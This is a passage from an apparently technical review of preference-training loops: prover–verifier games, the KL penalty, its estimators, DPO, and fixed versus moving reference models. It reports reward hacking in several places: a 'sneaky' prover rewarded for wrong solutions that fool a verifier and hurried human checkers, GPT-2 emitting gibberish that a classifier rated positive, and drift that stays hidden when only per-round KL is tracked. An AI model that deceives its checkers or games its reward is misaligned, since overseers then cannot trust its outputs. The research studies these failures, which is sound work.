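Kim and colleagues gave their critic more reward when the policy improved. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, set a policy partly against its judge to find out whether people can also check text that a weaker model can check.

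The experiment used grade-school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The smaller model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger one, the *prover*, wrote solutions in one of two roles, named in its prompt. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. For example, if a wrong solution scored 1.5 points above the verifier's average for that problem, the prover earned +1.5 in the sneaky role and −1.5 in the helpful one. Any solution that scored below the average earned −1 in either role.

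After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the original and earlier provers, half of them correct and half incorrect. They also restarted the prover from its original weights. Only the verifier's growing set of training examples carried over, much as the accumulated labels did in Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. In separate attacks, new provers also took longer to fool later verifiers.

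Kirchner and colleagues then gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. A prover trained only for correct answers solved the most problems, but people judged its solutions less accurately than the original model's. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, and by the end they were as easy to judge as the original model's. The helpful prover also solved more problems than the original model, but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax.

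People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which suggests that solutions that deceived a small model could also deceive a hurried person. That finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, and all the results concern one easy type of problem. They support the limited claim that a weaker verifier can stand in for a person with little time when checking short maths solutions.

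Training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

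### Whether opposed incentives explain the difference

A judge trained on deceptive solutions might keep catching them, while a judge and policy that are rewarded together might converge on the same mistake. That would explain why the prover–verifier game went well and *Meta-Rewarding* had problems, but the other cases don't fit the pattern.

| Method | Outside standard during training | Weights | A role rewarded for fooling the judge? | Result |
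|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding* | None | Shared | No | Better answers, grades bunched near the top |
| Code writing with judging and repair | Unit tests | Shared | No | Large drift, slightly lower held-out scores |
| Iterated RLHF | New labels from a larger model | Separate | No | Less exploitation each round |
| Adapting critics | Frozen larger model | Separate | No | Writing that people preferred |
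| Prover–verifier, two roles | True answers | Separate | Yes | Solutions that people could check |
| Prover–verifier, one role | True answers | Separate | No | Verifier harder to fool, no clear gain for people |

The last two rows come from the closest thing to a direct test. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without assigned roles, in which the prover earned only the verifier's score and trained until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then labelled its solutions using the true answers and trained the next verifier on them. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, even though no role was assigned to deceive it. But human contractors judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. The contractor test was another flawed pilot, so it gives only weak evidence that the opposed roles made solutions easier for people to check.

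Training models against each other can also fail when the correct answer is available. Batjargal and Tomuro cite work by Choi and colleagues in which a model practised repairing code with bugs it had generated itself. It became better at fixing those bugs but worse at fixing bugs written by people.

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of a Qwen model and a critic to tell the generated text from real Qwen text. After five rounds, an independent judge scored how genuine the texts seemed, giving the generated text an average of 0.68 and the real text 0.66. When the critic chose the best of four generated texts, the score rose to 0.82. Generated text that scores higher than real text has probably exaggerated some feature that judges associate with real text. Wang, whose paper promotes a data service built on the method, also found that a critic smaller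 than the generator learned shortcuts, unlike Kirchner and colleagues' small verifiers.

A stable standard from outside the model and judge explains more of these results than opposed incentives between them do. The standard can be an answer key, new labels or a stronger frozen model, though a frozen model also makes errors. In the code study, where the model learned several jobs in the same weights, outside ground truth was not enough to prevent drift. Separate weights may help there, but none of these studies compared shared and separate weights with everything else held equal. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no unified explanation for why self-training loops degrade.

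## The KL penalty: what it does in a single round

The original model can also serve as a fixed standard. A frozen copy of it assigns a probability to any text, and those probabilities stay the same throughout training, though they don't show which answers are correct. The KL penalty uses them to penalize the policy for writing text that the original model would rarely have written.

### The objective and its solution

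For each prompt, the trainer looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where β is the penalty weight. In practice, the trainer subtracts β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) from each output's reward, which gives the same total on average.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in full. The best policy gives each output y the probability

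best(y) = reference(y) × e^(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of reference(y) × e^(reward(y)/β) over all possible outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes two steps. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

reward(y) = β × ln(best(y) / reference(y)) + β × ln Z.

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

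β × ln Z − β × KL(policy, best).

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the best policy.

Only differences between rewards matter here, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The formula for majority voting in He et al. is the special case in which every reward is 0 or 1.

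### Why improbable outputs stay rare

Suppose the original model ends one in a thousand replies to bank customers with a blessing. The judge scores these replies 2 points above all others, and β is 1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 2-point lead means the judge picks the reply with a blessing in 88% of comparisons. Replies with a blessing have a total weight of 0.001 × e², or 0.0074, and all other replies have a total weight of 0.999. After the round, replies with a blessing therefore make up 0.0074 / 1.0064, or about 0.7%, of the model's replies.

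The odd reply becomes seven times as common but remains rare, because making it frequent would cost more than it earns.

| Share of odd replies | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| 0.73% (best policy) | 0.0147 | 0.0083 | 0.0064 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.76 | −1.76 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 6.91 | −4.91 |

One round multiplies the odds of the odd reply by e^(lead/β), where the lead is the judge's preference for it in points. The reply starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so its share reaches half when the lead is about 6.9 times β. With the lead fixed at 2 points, the KL penalty's protection against the odd reply disappears quite suddenly as β falls.

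| β | Share of odd replies after one round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% |
| 0.3 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 96% |

If the judge's scores fall within a known range, no output can become more than e^(range/β) times as common as it was before the round. For scores between 0 and 1, that limit is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 22,000 times at β = 0.1. Self-Rewarded Training uses a weight of 0.001, at which a reward of 1 offsets the penalty on up to 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

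The formula protects much less against faults the original model already has. If 30% of its replies open by praising the customer's question, and the judge gives those replies the same 2-point lead, their share rises to 76% in one round at β = 1. The limit on rare outputs also holds only for one round with one reference model. If the bank made the new policy the reference and repeated the round, the odds would grow by another factor of e².

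The solution is the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested how close real training comes to it. For a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward, the study estimated the best policy by sampling many texts from the reference and reweighting them by e^(reward/β). After two million training samples, the real policy earned clearly less reward than the best policy at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. Some of a real policy's drift from the reference is therefore unnecessary for the reward it earns, and the formula does not predict this extra drift.

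### Melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (*Sequence Tutor*, 2016) brought the penalty to models that generate sequences. They took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note and kept a frozen copy as the prior. They then rewarded the network for melodies that followed rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key.

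A control model trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The three versions that used the frozen copy stayed closer to it over three million steps. They also cut the share of notes in excessive repetitions from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original model's. The listening test left out the rules-only model, so it can't show how much staying close to the frozen copy helped.

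One of the three versions rewarded notes that were probable under the frozen copy but left out the entropy part of the divergence. Listeners liked it about as much as the better of the two full versions. Dropping the entropy part also did no harm in Lu and colleagues' translation game.

In the second experiment, the model generated molecules, written as strings of characters, and was rewarded for those that were valid and had drug-like properties. It could exploit this reward by writing a lone "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties for both. Even then, the trained model wrote simpler molecules with more carbon than the original model did, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. This is partly because carbon was already very likely under the original model, so the anchor did little to discourage it. The anchor has the same weakness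 in the example of replies that praise the customer.

### Training with too little penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. In one test, they removed the KL penalty and used a classifier trained on product reviews as the reward. The model then produced the same string after every passage, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly" and ending in repetitions of "easily". The classifier rated its outputs 99.97% positive on average. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output produced more varied gibberish. Such a bonus doesn't keep the model's output close to English, so the penalty has to measure distance from a model of English.

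In the main runs, human labellers judged only the style of the continuations, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A coding error showed that the penalty kept the language natural but did not keep the content acceptable. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the training still held the model close to natural language. Because the labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write such text fluently after any passage.

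Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the effect of weakening the penalty. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons and a β of 0.05 in the main runs. After adjusting for length, they found that people preferred the larger model's summaries to the original posters' own about 65% of the time.

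A separate experiment used an earlier reward model to train policies at a range of β values, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. The summaries improved under a strong penalty. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model predicted more improvement, but labellers preferred the summaries less often, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with their choices.

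One of the most extreme summarization policies had a KL divergence of about 250 nats. It summarized a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of complaints and a plea for help. The misspelling "postponees" recurs in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a job search. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The judge was a model trained on human choices, so a judge can develop odd preferences of its own even when people supplied all the labels.

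Other developers use the divergence as a warning sign. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20 nats, because larger values tended to come with repetitive reward hacking. Lambert says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it is a sum over every possible text. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are more than 10^225 possible texts of 48 tokens. The usual estimate from sampled text, the average of ln(policy/reference), is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

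Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes two steadier alternatives. One averages half the square of the log ratio, which is slightly biased. The other adds a correction to the log ratio:

ln(policy/reference) + (reference/policy − 1).

The correction averages exactly zero over the policy's own samples, so it leaves the long-run average unchanged. It also makes every estimate zero or higher. The table applies all three to the three replies about a refused loan, where the true divergence was 0.395 nats.

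| Reply drawn | Chance under the policy | Log ratio | Half the square | Corrected log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 20% | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Answer with a caveat | 20% | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Answer after a paragraph of sympathy | 60% | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| Average | | 0.395 | 0.462 | 0.395 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The corrected version has about a fifth of the spread of the plain log ratio. The scored tokens must come from the policy itself, according to PyTorch's training library documentation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. On text from any other source, such as human-written answers, the result still measures difference, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

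*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in another way. At each position in a sampled text, it replaces the log ratio for the sampled token with the exact divergence over all possible next tokens. This is feasible because each model already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

These figures depend on whether divergence is measured per text or per token. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so 250 nats over a summary of about 48 tokens is roughly 5 nats per token. At that rate, the policy typically assigns each token it writes more than 100 times the probability that the reference model does.

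### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty is a *reverse* KL divergence because it averages over the policy's own outputs, whereas the *forward* KL averages over the reference model's outputs. As Lambert explains, training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts minimises the forward KL from those texts, while reinforcement learning with the penalty minimises the reverse KL from the best policy. The claim about reinforcement learning follows from the derivation above, since the only part of the objective that depends on the policy is −β × KL(policy, best).

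Reverse and forward KL penalize different changes. Suppose 5% of a policy's outputs are a kind of text that the reference model produces one time in a million, and the policy otherwise behaves like the reference. The reverse KL is 0.49 nats and the forward KL is 0.05. Suppose instead that a policy stops giving half of the reference model's usual answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to text that the reference often writes.

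The reverse direction is therefore the better choice for keeping out odd text, but it penalizes lost variety lightly. If a policy collapses onto a single answer that the reference already gives half the time, the penalty is only 0.69 nats.

Training code can accidentally switch the penalty from the reverse KL to the forward KL, which is weaker against rare, odd text. Some code does this by putting the corrected estimate straight into the loss and differentiating it while treating the sampled text as fixed. The estimate still averages to the reverse KL, but the update reduces the forward KL. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the reverse KL.

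### The penalty inside DPO

DPO never computes a KL divergence. It puts the equation for the reward from the proof above into the Bradley–Terry model. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so β × ln Z drops out of the difference between their rewards, and the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β × ln(policy(w)/reference(w)) − β × ln(policy(l)/reference(l))).

Here w is the preferred output, l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in rewards into the probability that one output is preferred to the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, entering only through the reference model.

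In the blessing example, the judge prefers the odd reply in 88% of comparisons. With enough pairs and β = 1, the loss is lowest when the ratio of odd to ordinary replies has grown by a factor of e², which again brings the odd reply's share to about 0.7%. But if the judge chooses the odd reply every time, the loss keeps falling as that ratio grows, so the ratio keeps rising until training ends.

The way a developer records the judge's verdicts therefore affects how well the penalty limits the model's movement. Bai and colleagues' clamp of 40% to 60%, for example, caps one answer's lead over the other at about 0.4 points. At β = 1, a lead of that size multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

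To test whether the implicit penalty works, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. They compared the reward each method reached at each level of KL divergence, because a slightly higher reward isn't an improvement if it takes much more drift. Across 22 runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every level, beating even standard reinforcement learning with direct access to the classifier's scores. The task was simple and lasted a single round, so this is good evidence that DPO keeps a model close to the original under easy conditions.

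DPO also needs the right reference model, ideally the one that generated the response pairs. When that model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues trained a substitute to imitate the preferred responses before running DPO.

### Choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. But runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each step:

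error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2;

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5. This is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL is 9, β falls by 1%. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, so one noisy estimate can't destabilize training. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text, over 24-token continuations.

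Lambert traces the idea to an earlier variant of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Developers have since mostly returned to a small fixed value, such as 0.05, or dropped the penalty on tasks with checkable answers.

Some recent methods vary β in other ways. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set β separately for each preference pair and report better results on chatbot benchmarks than with a fixed β. For image generators, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, adjust the penalty's strength according to the reward, which speeds up early learning and later limits how much the generator exploits flaws in the reward model.

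A KL target has the advantage that the scale of the rewards stops mattering, because the controller rescales β to match. But the target limits only how far the policy moves, while the judge's preferences determine how it changes, and targets of this size allow a lot of movement. Writing the blessing in every reply takes 6.9 nats of KL, so a 10-nat target would permit it, and a 6-nat target would permit it in about 91% of replies.

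Two methods can also do different amounts of harm at the same KL divergence from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the original model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6.6 nats for n = 2,048. At the same average reward, people found the two methods' summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

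## Repeated rounds: keeping the anchor fixed or letting it move

The KL penalty keeps a rare output rare for one round with one reference model, and the developer has to choose a reference again before the next round. A *fixed anchor* is the same frozen copy of the original model in every round, while a *moving anchor* is the policy from the previous round. A moving anchor limits how far the policy can move in each round, but not how far it can move in total. Developers use it because it lets a policy keep improving, and Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that widely used open-source training tools support it.

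### How the rounds add up

One round multiplies each output's probability under the reference by e^(reward/β) and rescales. With a moving anchor, the second round multiplies the result of the first by the same factor again. Multiplying the factors adds their exponents, so if the judge's scores stay the same, the policy after n rounds is

policy(y) = original(y) × e^(n × reward(y)/β) / Z.

Five rounds at β = 1 therefore end where a single round at β = 0.2 would.

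In the blessing example, one reply in a thousand initially contains a blessing, blessings have a 2-point lead, and β = 1. With a moving anchor, each round multiplies the odds of a blessing by e², or about 7.4. With a fixed anchor, each round applies that factor to the original odds, so the increase doesn't compound.

| Round | Blessings, fixed anchor | Blessings, moving anchor | Moving anchor: KL from previous round (nats) | Moving anchor: KL from original model (nats) |
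|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 29% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 75% | 0.45 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 96% | 0.16 | 6.43 |

The moving penalty applies only to the KL from the previous round's policy. These per-round KLs add up to 0.97 nats over five rounds, while the policy ends 6.43 nats from the original model. A developer who tracks only the per-round KL would see small values, which fall in round five because few ordinary replies are left to change by then. Keeping the original model and also measuring the distance from it would reveal the drift.

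Starting out rare delays the spread of blessings only a little. They reach half of all replies after about 3.5 rounds if they start at one in a thousand, and after about 7 if they start at one in a million. Real training usually stops short of the best policy in each round, so blessings would spread more slowly, but they would still spread.

The two anchors also respond differently when the developer corrects the judge. Suppose the bank fixes the rubric after round five, so that the judge scores replies with and without blessings equally. With a fixed anchor, blessings fall back to one reply in a thousand after the next full round. With a moving anchor, they stay in 96% of replies, because the reference model already adds them at that rate and the new scores do not discourage them. To remove them, the judge would have to penalise them.

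A fixed anchor doesn't protect against a judge whose error grows. If the bank retrained the judge and the judge's preference for blessings rose from 2 points to 7, blessings would make up 52% of replies even with a fixed anchor.

### Mixing the two anchors

Chen and colleagues analyse a compromise, in which the reference for each round is a weighted geometric mixture of the current policy and the original model:

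reference(y) = current(y)^α × original(y)^(1 − α) / Z.

Setting α = 0 gives a fixed anchor and α = 1 a moving one. In each round, the reward accumulated in the exponent shrinks to α times its previous value, and then one new reward/β is added. The total multiple of reward/β is 1 after one round, 1 + α after two and 1 + α + α² after three, and it approaches 1/(1 − α). The policy therefore settles at

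policy(y) = original(y) × e^(reward(y) / (β(1 − α))) / Z.

In the long run, a mixed anchor is equivalent to a fixed anchor with the smaller penalty weight β(1 − α).

| α | Equivalent β with a fixed anchor | Blessings in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

At α = 0.8, the original model has a fifth of the weight in every reference, but the policy eventually drifts as far as it would in five rounds with a moving anchor. It gets there more slowly, with blessings in 45% of replies after five rounds and 88% after ten. The slower drift gives people more time to notice the problem, but β would have to be 5 to limit long-run drift as much as a fixed anchor does at β = 1.

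### When the judge compares outputs with each other

The bank's judge gives each reply an absolute score. Many judges instead pick the better of two outputs, so an output's reward depends on its competitors. Chen and colleagues study this case with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO in which an output's reward is its average chance of beating an output drawn from a pool. A share λ of the pool comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. In the formulas that follow, β is still the penalty weight, but Chen and colleagues use β for its reciprocal, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.

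A changing pool can sharpen preferences even when the anchor is fixed. Suppose answer A beats answer B 73% of the time, and both almost always beat a weak answer C. When the pool is almost entirely C, A wins about 99% of its comparisons and B about 98%, so their rewards differ by only 0.01. As the policy improves and its outputs fill the pool with equal parts A and B, the rewards become 0.62 and 0.38. At β = 0.1, a round against the weak pool multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 1.1, while a round against the stronger pool multiplies it by 10. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward gap widens whenever a few good answers are much better than a long tail of poor ones and the pool shifts towards the good ones.

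The long-run result depends on whether the judge's preferences are consistent. A judge might prefer an apologetic reply to a brief one for its warmth, the brief reply to a detailed one for its clarity, and the detailed reply to the apologetic one for its content. If each reply in such a cycle beats the next with probability ½ + a, Chen and colleagues show that the policy fails to settle when

α² + (aλ/β)² / 3 > 1.

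Once apologetic replies are common, detailed ones win most comparisons and become common themselves, which favours brief ones. With a fully moving anchor (α = 1), the condition holds for any β, as long as some of the pool comes from the current policy. But the instability can be very slow. If each kind of reply wins 80% of the comparisons in which it is favoured (a = 0.3), the whole pool comes from the policy and β = 1, the distance from an even mix grows by only about 1.5% per round. It takes about 47 rounds to double, so the cycle would hardly matter over a handful of rounds.

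The policy converges to a single mixture from any starting point if

α + λ × M / (2β) < 1,

where M measures how far the judge's win probabilities depart from 50% (formally, the spectral norm of the table of win probabilities after subtracting ½ from each entry). In the 80% cycle, M is 0.52. With a fixed anchor and λ = 1, the condition guarantees convergence when β is above 0.26, while the earlier formula gives instability below 0.17. With α = 0.8, the guarantee requires a β above 1.3, although instability begins only below 0.29, so the condition is cautious. It also guarantees only that the policy settles, and people may still dislike the mixture it settles on.

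Consistent preferences lead to a loss of variety. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge ranks all outputs in one order and that its preference for one output over another never weakens as the gap in rank grows. With a fully moving anchor, variety eventually falls in every round, and the judge's favourite ends up with all the probability. With α below 1, other outputs keep some probability, but the favourite's share approaches 100% as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. If the favourite is also the best answer, the harm is lost variety, which may not matter for an arithmetic problem but does for writing a letter. If people would reject the favourite, the loop has reached idiosyncratic agreement.

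Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference model can't fundamentally prevent this concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. This seems too strong for α below 1. In the long-run formula for a mixed anchor, the original probability keeps its full weight, so with α = 0.8 a blessing that started in one reply in a million would end up in about 2% of replies instead of 96%. Only a large enough 1/(β(1 − α)) outweighs the original probability.

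To test the formulas on real preferences, the researchers used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored models' answers on several qualities. They took four answers to each prompt, picked one quality at random for each pair of answers, and converted the difference in scores on that quality into a probability of winning. This gave 118 sets with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with consistent ones. They then ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds on each set, starting with all four answers equally likely.

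In the cyclic sets, the policy swung more on average as α or λ/β increased, though the size of the swings varied widely between sets. In the consistent sets, raising either one reduced variety to nearly zero. The researchers trained no language model, and each policy chose among only four answers. Picking a random quality for each pair also makes cycles more likely than judging every pair by the same standard would. The test is therefore good evidence that real ratings contain enough structure to produce both the swings and the loss of variety in the formulas, but weak evidence of how often either occurs in training.

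### A guarantee about the model's own confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a loop with a moving anchor. With the current model as the reference and its own log-probability as the reward, the one-round solution becomes

new policy(y) = current(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z.

At β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1. The table shows this for the three replies about a refused loan, starting from the original model's probabilities.

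| Reply | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| Answer with a caveat | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Answer after a paragraph of sympathy | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

This loop selects the most likely reply, whatever its quality, so three rounds remove the caveat from almost every letter even if it is legally necessary. The loop also removes rare, odd replies, so it fails differently from one whose judge favours blessings.

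The paper's main theorem bounds how often the trained model is unsure of its own top answer, measured as the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less, for any δ between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples per round, and the effect of an unsure starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem's "optimal response" is the model's own most likely response, and the bound does not involve human preferences or correct answers.

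The guarantee therefore covers internal consistency, not human approval. A model that answers "1" to every question, as in the collapsed majority-vote runs, would satisfy it perfectly. According to the paper, the early rounds do not aim to fit an outside preference. Even in the later stage, which the paper describes as efficient learning, the theorem measures success by the model's confidence in its own answer. The result is useful when the model's most likely answer is usually right, because a model that spreads its probability thinly can miss that answer when it writes one word at a time. The theorem also doesn't directly explain the gains of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, because that model used written grades.

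### Experiments that favour a moving anchor

The clearest case for letting the anchor move comes from math problems with known answers. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma 7B to solve problems by reasoning and running Python code. In each of three rounds, the model made up to 30 attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. The model was then trained with a version of DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt.

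| Training | β | School problems solved (GSM8K) | Harder problems solved (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed anchor | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Moving anchor | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Moving anchor | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Moving anchor | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

At the same β, the moving anchor gained more than twice as much as the fixed one on both tests. Xiong and colleagues explain that a fixed anchor keeps the policy near the original model, while a moving anchor limits only the size of each step. Over many rounds, training with a moving anchor therefore maximises the reward with no penalty. Moving far from the original model does little harm when the reward is for correct answers, but they expect the fixed anchor to better protect abilities outside the training task.

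The comparison includes the fixed anchor at only one penalty weight, which makes it less decisive. Three rounds with a moving anchor at β = 0.1 roughly correspond to a fixed anchor at β = 0.033, because the exponents add across rounds. A fixed anchor with that weaker penalty might have closed much of the gap.

Even with an answer key, the moving anchor quickly made the model's attempts more alike, while the share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. With β = 0.01, the first round brought the largest gain, probably because the model later produced too few different attempts to learn from. Taking a third of the attempts from the previous round's model raised the final MATH score from 49.5% to 51.2%. Given more than 16 tries per problem, the trained models solved no more problems than the starting model, so training had made existing solutions more frequent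 without adding new ones.

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar result from a smaller test, which trained small networks, not language models, to pick the best of four items from noisy labels. The anchor was either frozen or replaced every five passes through the data. Under heavy noise, the networks gave the best item a probability of 0.780 with a moving anchor and 0.702 with a fixed one. The moving anchor did better in three of four settings and slightly worse in the fourth, where the test data differed from the training data. But the fixed anchor had received only 30 steps of training, so moving it mostly meant replacing a weak reference. The labels were also noisy versions of a true score that the policy could not influence.

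### Noisy labels and averaged anchors

Fu and Xue (2026) show in *TPMM-DPO* how label quality changes the outcome. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds with a moving anchor, using a larger reward model to choose the preferred outputs. They then reversed a share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

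| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean labels, the moving anchor improved the model in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels reversed, the model lost some of its gains in the third round. With 70% reversed, the model got worse each round, as adding the exponents predicts for a judge that is usually wrong.

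The last column comes from a merged anchor, a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, including the starting one. The researchers fit the weights to preference data and add a term that discourages relying on a single model. With 10% of the labels reversed, a plain average reached 63.7% and the fitted weights 68.4%. Like a mixed anchor, a merged anchor keeps some influence from earlier models, but it averages parameters instead of probabilities. Merging didn't help when the labels carried no information. Fu and Xue report no run with a plain fixed anchor, so their results don't show whether merging beats keeping the original model.

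Two earlier variants let the anchor move. Trust-region DPO, named after methods that limit the size of each update, either blends the current policy into the reference gradually or replaces the reference at intervals. Stepwise DPO divides the preference data into parts and uses the policy trained on one part as the reference for the next. Both control how fast the anchor moves. If the judge's bias persists, moving the anchor more slowly only delays the drift, unless the original model keeps a permanent share of the reference.

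### Answers that grow longer each round

Longer answers are the best-documented habit that builds up when DPO runs repeatedly. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) first compared single rounds of training on Mistral-7B, using the same reward model to rank the outputs. The trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when the training pairs came from other models and 2,198 when they came from the model itself. Training on the model's own pairs also raised the win rate against a GPT-4 baseline from 16.4% to 25.2%. After an adjustment for length, the rise was only from 20.8% to 23.7%, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

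Further rounds, with the reference updated each time, raised the scores and made the answers even longer. Shen and colleagues suspect that a model's own outputs are too alike to rank reliably. On their similarity measure, preferred and rejected outputs scored 0.86 when the model had written both and 0.64 when they came from other models. DPO pushes the two apart anyway, so a small, consistent bias in the ranking can have a large effect.

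The remedy makes DPO aim for a wider gap between the two outputs' probabilities when the reference model already gives the preferred output the higher probability, and a narrower gap when it doesn't. An added imitation term keeps the preferred output's probability from falling. At a given length, models trained this way scored better than models trained with plain DPO. The method suits length bias because a reference model usually gives long texts lower probabilities, so the method usually aims for a narrower gap when the judge prefers the longer output. But it aims for the widest gaps where the reference model and the judge agree, so with a moving anchor it would strengthen any bias that the reference model had already acquired.

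### Planting a trait and watching it grow

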